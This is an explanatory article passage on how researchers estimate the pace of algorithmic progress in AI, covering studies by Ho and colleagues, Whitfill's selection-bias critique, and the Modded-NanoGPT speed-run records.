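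The coefficient 0.019 in the equation for *D* measures the improvement in data use, and its interval runs from −0.036 to 0.089. If it were zero, the halving time would be 8.1 months for every reachable target. The published tenfold difference therefore depends on a coefficient that is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

Erdil and Besiroglu thought Hernandez and Brown had found a slower rate, a halving time of 16 months, partly because Hernandez and Brown chose an easy target. Erdil and Besiroglu's table does not support this, since it gives a halving time of 7.7 months for 60% accuracy, which is close to AlexNet's. The difference must come mostly from the choice of models, the way of counting compute or the form of the equation. It may also be chance, since 16 months lies within Erdil and Besiroglu's interval.

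### The same approach for language models

Ho and colleagues adapted the method to language models in 2024. They collected about 230 usable models, tested on predicting text from Wikipedia and from an older collection called Penn Treebank. Their starting point was a scaling law, which predicts a model's error *L* from its number of parameters *N* and the amount of training text *D*:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

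*E* is the error that no model can avoid. Progress appears as exponential growth in "effective" parameters and "effective" data, so a newer model performs as if it were larger and had been trained on more data. Training compute is proportional to *N* × *D*, so the two growth rates add. If effective parameters double every 24 months and effective data every 12, effective compute doubles every 8 months.

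They tried about 90 versions of this equation and compared how well each predicted models left out of the fit. The preferred version gave the 8.4 months that later work still cites. Pooling the ten best versions gave 7.8 months. The pooled interval is wider, at 1.5 to 17.6 months instead of 4.5 to 14.3, because it includes some of the uncertainty about which equation is right.

The central estimate has changed less than the interval. In its 2026 review, Epoch AI lists the study's result as a threefold reduction a year, with an interval of 1.5 to 64 times after a data update, or halving times of about 2 to 21 months. A bug that the economist Parker Whitfill found in the code had little effect on the numbers.

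Even hundreds of models do not help much when compute and methods improve together. When Ho and colleagues left out the transformers, nearly half the data, the central estimate was still 8.8 months, but the interval ran from −30.6 to 34.8 months. They also could not separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better training text.

### Differences between laboratories

Both studies assume that every laboratory has equally good methods at any given time. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that this assumption is wrong and can bias the estimated rate. Laboratories choose how much compute and data to use, and they may choose differently if they know their methods are good.

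Whitfill simplifies the scaling law to its data term. The logarithm of the error then falls by β for each unit increase in ln *D* and by a further amount, *g*, each year. The estimated rate of progress is *g*/β. If laboratories with better methods also use more data, β includes some of the effect of those methods, so it comes out too high and progress looks too slow. If better methods instead let laboratories use less data, β comes out too low and progress looks too fast.

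Either is plausible. A company with strong engineers may be good at both gathering data and designing algorithms. But a company that already has the best model may see no need to pay for a larger training run.

Whitfill simulated the problem using the actual dates and dataset sizes from the study by Ho and colleagues, with a true rate of 45% a year. The fit gave 16.5% when the correlation between data and quality of methods was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. These figures depend heavily on how much the laboratories are assumed to differ.

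Some evidence suggests that the published rate is too fast. Experiments that keep the algorithm fixed put β at about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues estimated 0.04. Dividing by a β that is nine times too small would make progress look nine times too fast, and correcting it would lengthen an 8.4-month halving time to more than six years. Anson Ho, the study's first author, called the criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in the review for Epoch AI.

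Whitfill presents the factor of nine as a first pass, and the note's own formulas imply that selection cannot explain the whole gap between the two values of β. A β that is too low also makes *g* too high, by the error in β times the yearly growth of ln *D*. The fitted *g* was only about 0.036. If selection had lowered β from 0.37 to 0.04, true progress would have been negative unless datasets grew by less than about 12% a year, and they almost certainly grew faster. Ho and colleagues had attributed the gap to the scale of the models in their data.

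A much smaller bias would still matter. If datasets grew by 65% a year and the true β were 0.06 instead of 0.04, the real rate of progress would be about half the estimate.

Comparing models within a family, as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* did with Meta's Llama models, avoids part of the problem. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* does the same with Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, measuring capability by the length of the tasks that a model can complete. A single slope γ for both families explained 91% of the variation that remained after allowing for differences between families and benchmarks. The paper's theory then implies

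growth of algorithmic efficiency = (growth of task length)/γ − growth of compute.

Laboratories' choices no longer distort γ, but the two growth rates still come from comparing models from different years, and γ is estimated from only two families. Whitfill's preferred solution is experiments that assign compute or algorithms at random, which few people can afford at the scale of a leading model.

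### Records measured under fixed rules

Better measurements are easy to get at small scale. One source is the NanoGPT speed-run, the volunteer contest that Gundlach analysed. The rules in *Modded-NanoGPT*, the project's public code repository, require every entry to use eight Nvidia H100 chips and the same stream of training text. The target is an average error of 3.28 or less in predicting text from a collection called FineWeb.

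Training runs vary by chance, so a contributor has to supply enough of them to show at p < 0.01 that the average meets the target. Organisers waive this requirement for changes that only make the code run faster, and this exception let in some records that missed the target. Later tests showed that records 23 and 24, and probably 22 and 25, averaged 3.281. Keller Jordan, who runs the competition, let them stand because the fault probably came from an earlier change that Jordan had made.

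A change in timing rules and software can shift a measured time by more than a new record does. Record 21 took 2.933 minutes in January 2025. After the rules changed and the software was updated, the same method took 3.014 minutes. The next three records, at 2.990, 2.979 and 2.966 minutes, were all slower than the original time, so none of them would have counted as a record without the re-timing.

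By October 2025, contributors had cut the training time from 45 to 2.345 minutes over 41 records. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, counts 77 records by March 2026, and 4o4 AI's *Evidence on AI R&D progress from NanoGPT* reports that the training time had fallen to 1.43 minutes by then.

| Period | Training time (minutes) | Halving time (months) |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 to January 2025 | 45 to 2.93 | 2 |
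| January to October 2025 | 3.01 (re-timed) to 2.35 | 25 |
| October 2025 to March 2026 | 2.35 to 1.43 | about 7 |

Nobody has to estimate these values from company announcements. Errors of a few per cent cannot explain such differences, so the pace itself changed more than tenfold. Better measurement removes most of the noise in a record series, but progress can still be uneven.

The fast start also shows how much the estimated trend depends on the first record. The 45-minute baseline was not an attempt at speed. Nine days later, Jordan reached 31.4 minutes by tuning the learning rate and adding rotary embeddings, an existing way to encode the position of words. A second track, for a model about three times as large, began at 5.8 hours. Its first competitive entry used methods from the small track and took 29.3 minutes, which was 12 times faster. The next six records together cut the time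 by only about a sixth.

It is unclear which period the gain belongs to. Spreading the 31-fold reduction over the 22 months of the competition gives a factor of about 6.6 a year. Gundlach got a factor of 1.6 a year by starting from the original GPT-2 of 2019 and spreading a similar gain over seven years. The lower figure is a better guide to how fast the field found these methods, since volunteers could use years of published research from the first day.

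The competition measures time, not operations, but the two have fallen together. By early 2025 the time had fallen 15-fold and the training text needed almost 14-fold, from 10 billion tokens to 0.73 billion, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Modded-NanoGPT*, an archived copy of the project's page. Gundlach estimates that improvements that do not reduce the number of operations made training only about 1.1 times faster over the whole competition.

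Fixed rules also exclude some kinds of progress, such as better training text. The model has 124 million parameters, and Jordan expects some of the tricks to fail at larger sizes. In October 2024, when the small model trained about 3.5 times as fast as the baseline, a version with 1.5 billion parameters matched GPT-2 at a cost 2.5 times lower than its own baseline's. The two comparisons use different tests, but they suggest that most of the gain carried over to the larger model.

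Repeated runs do not remove selection bias completely either. METR points out that the list omits failed ideas. If contributors tried 1,000 methods that only just missed the target, up to ten could pass a test at p < 0.01 by luck. That many attempts is now realistic, since Prime Intellect, an AI company, has released about 10,000 logs of training runs by AI agents searching for speed-run records. Rerunning each apparent record with new random seeds would remove most of this bias.

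Andrej Karpathy, who wrote the original baseline, has also tracked the cost of matching the largest GPT-2 model when the training text and hardware can change. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy's figures of about $43,000 in 2019 and $73 in January 2026, a 600-fold fall, or 2.5 times a year. Gundlach estimates that computation became roughly ten times cheaper between 2019 and 2024. Dividing out that drop leaves a 60-fold gain, or about 1.8 times a year, from better methods, better text and fuller use of the chips.
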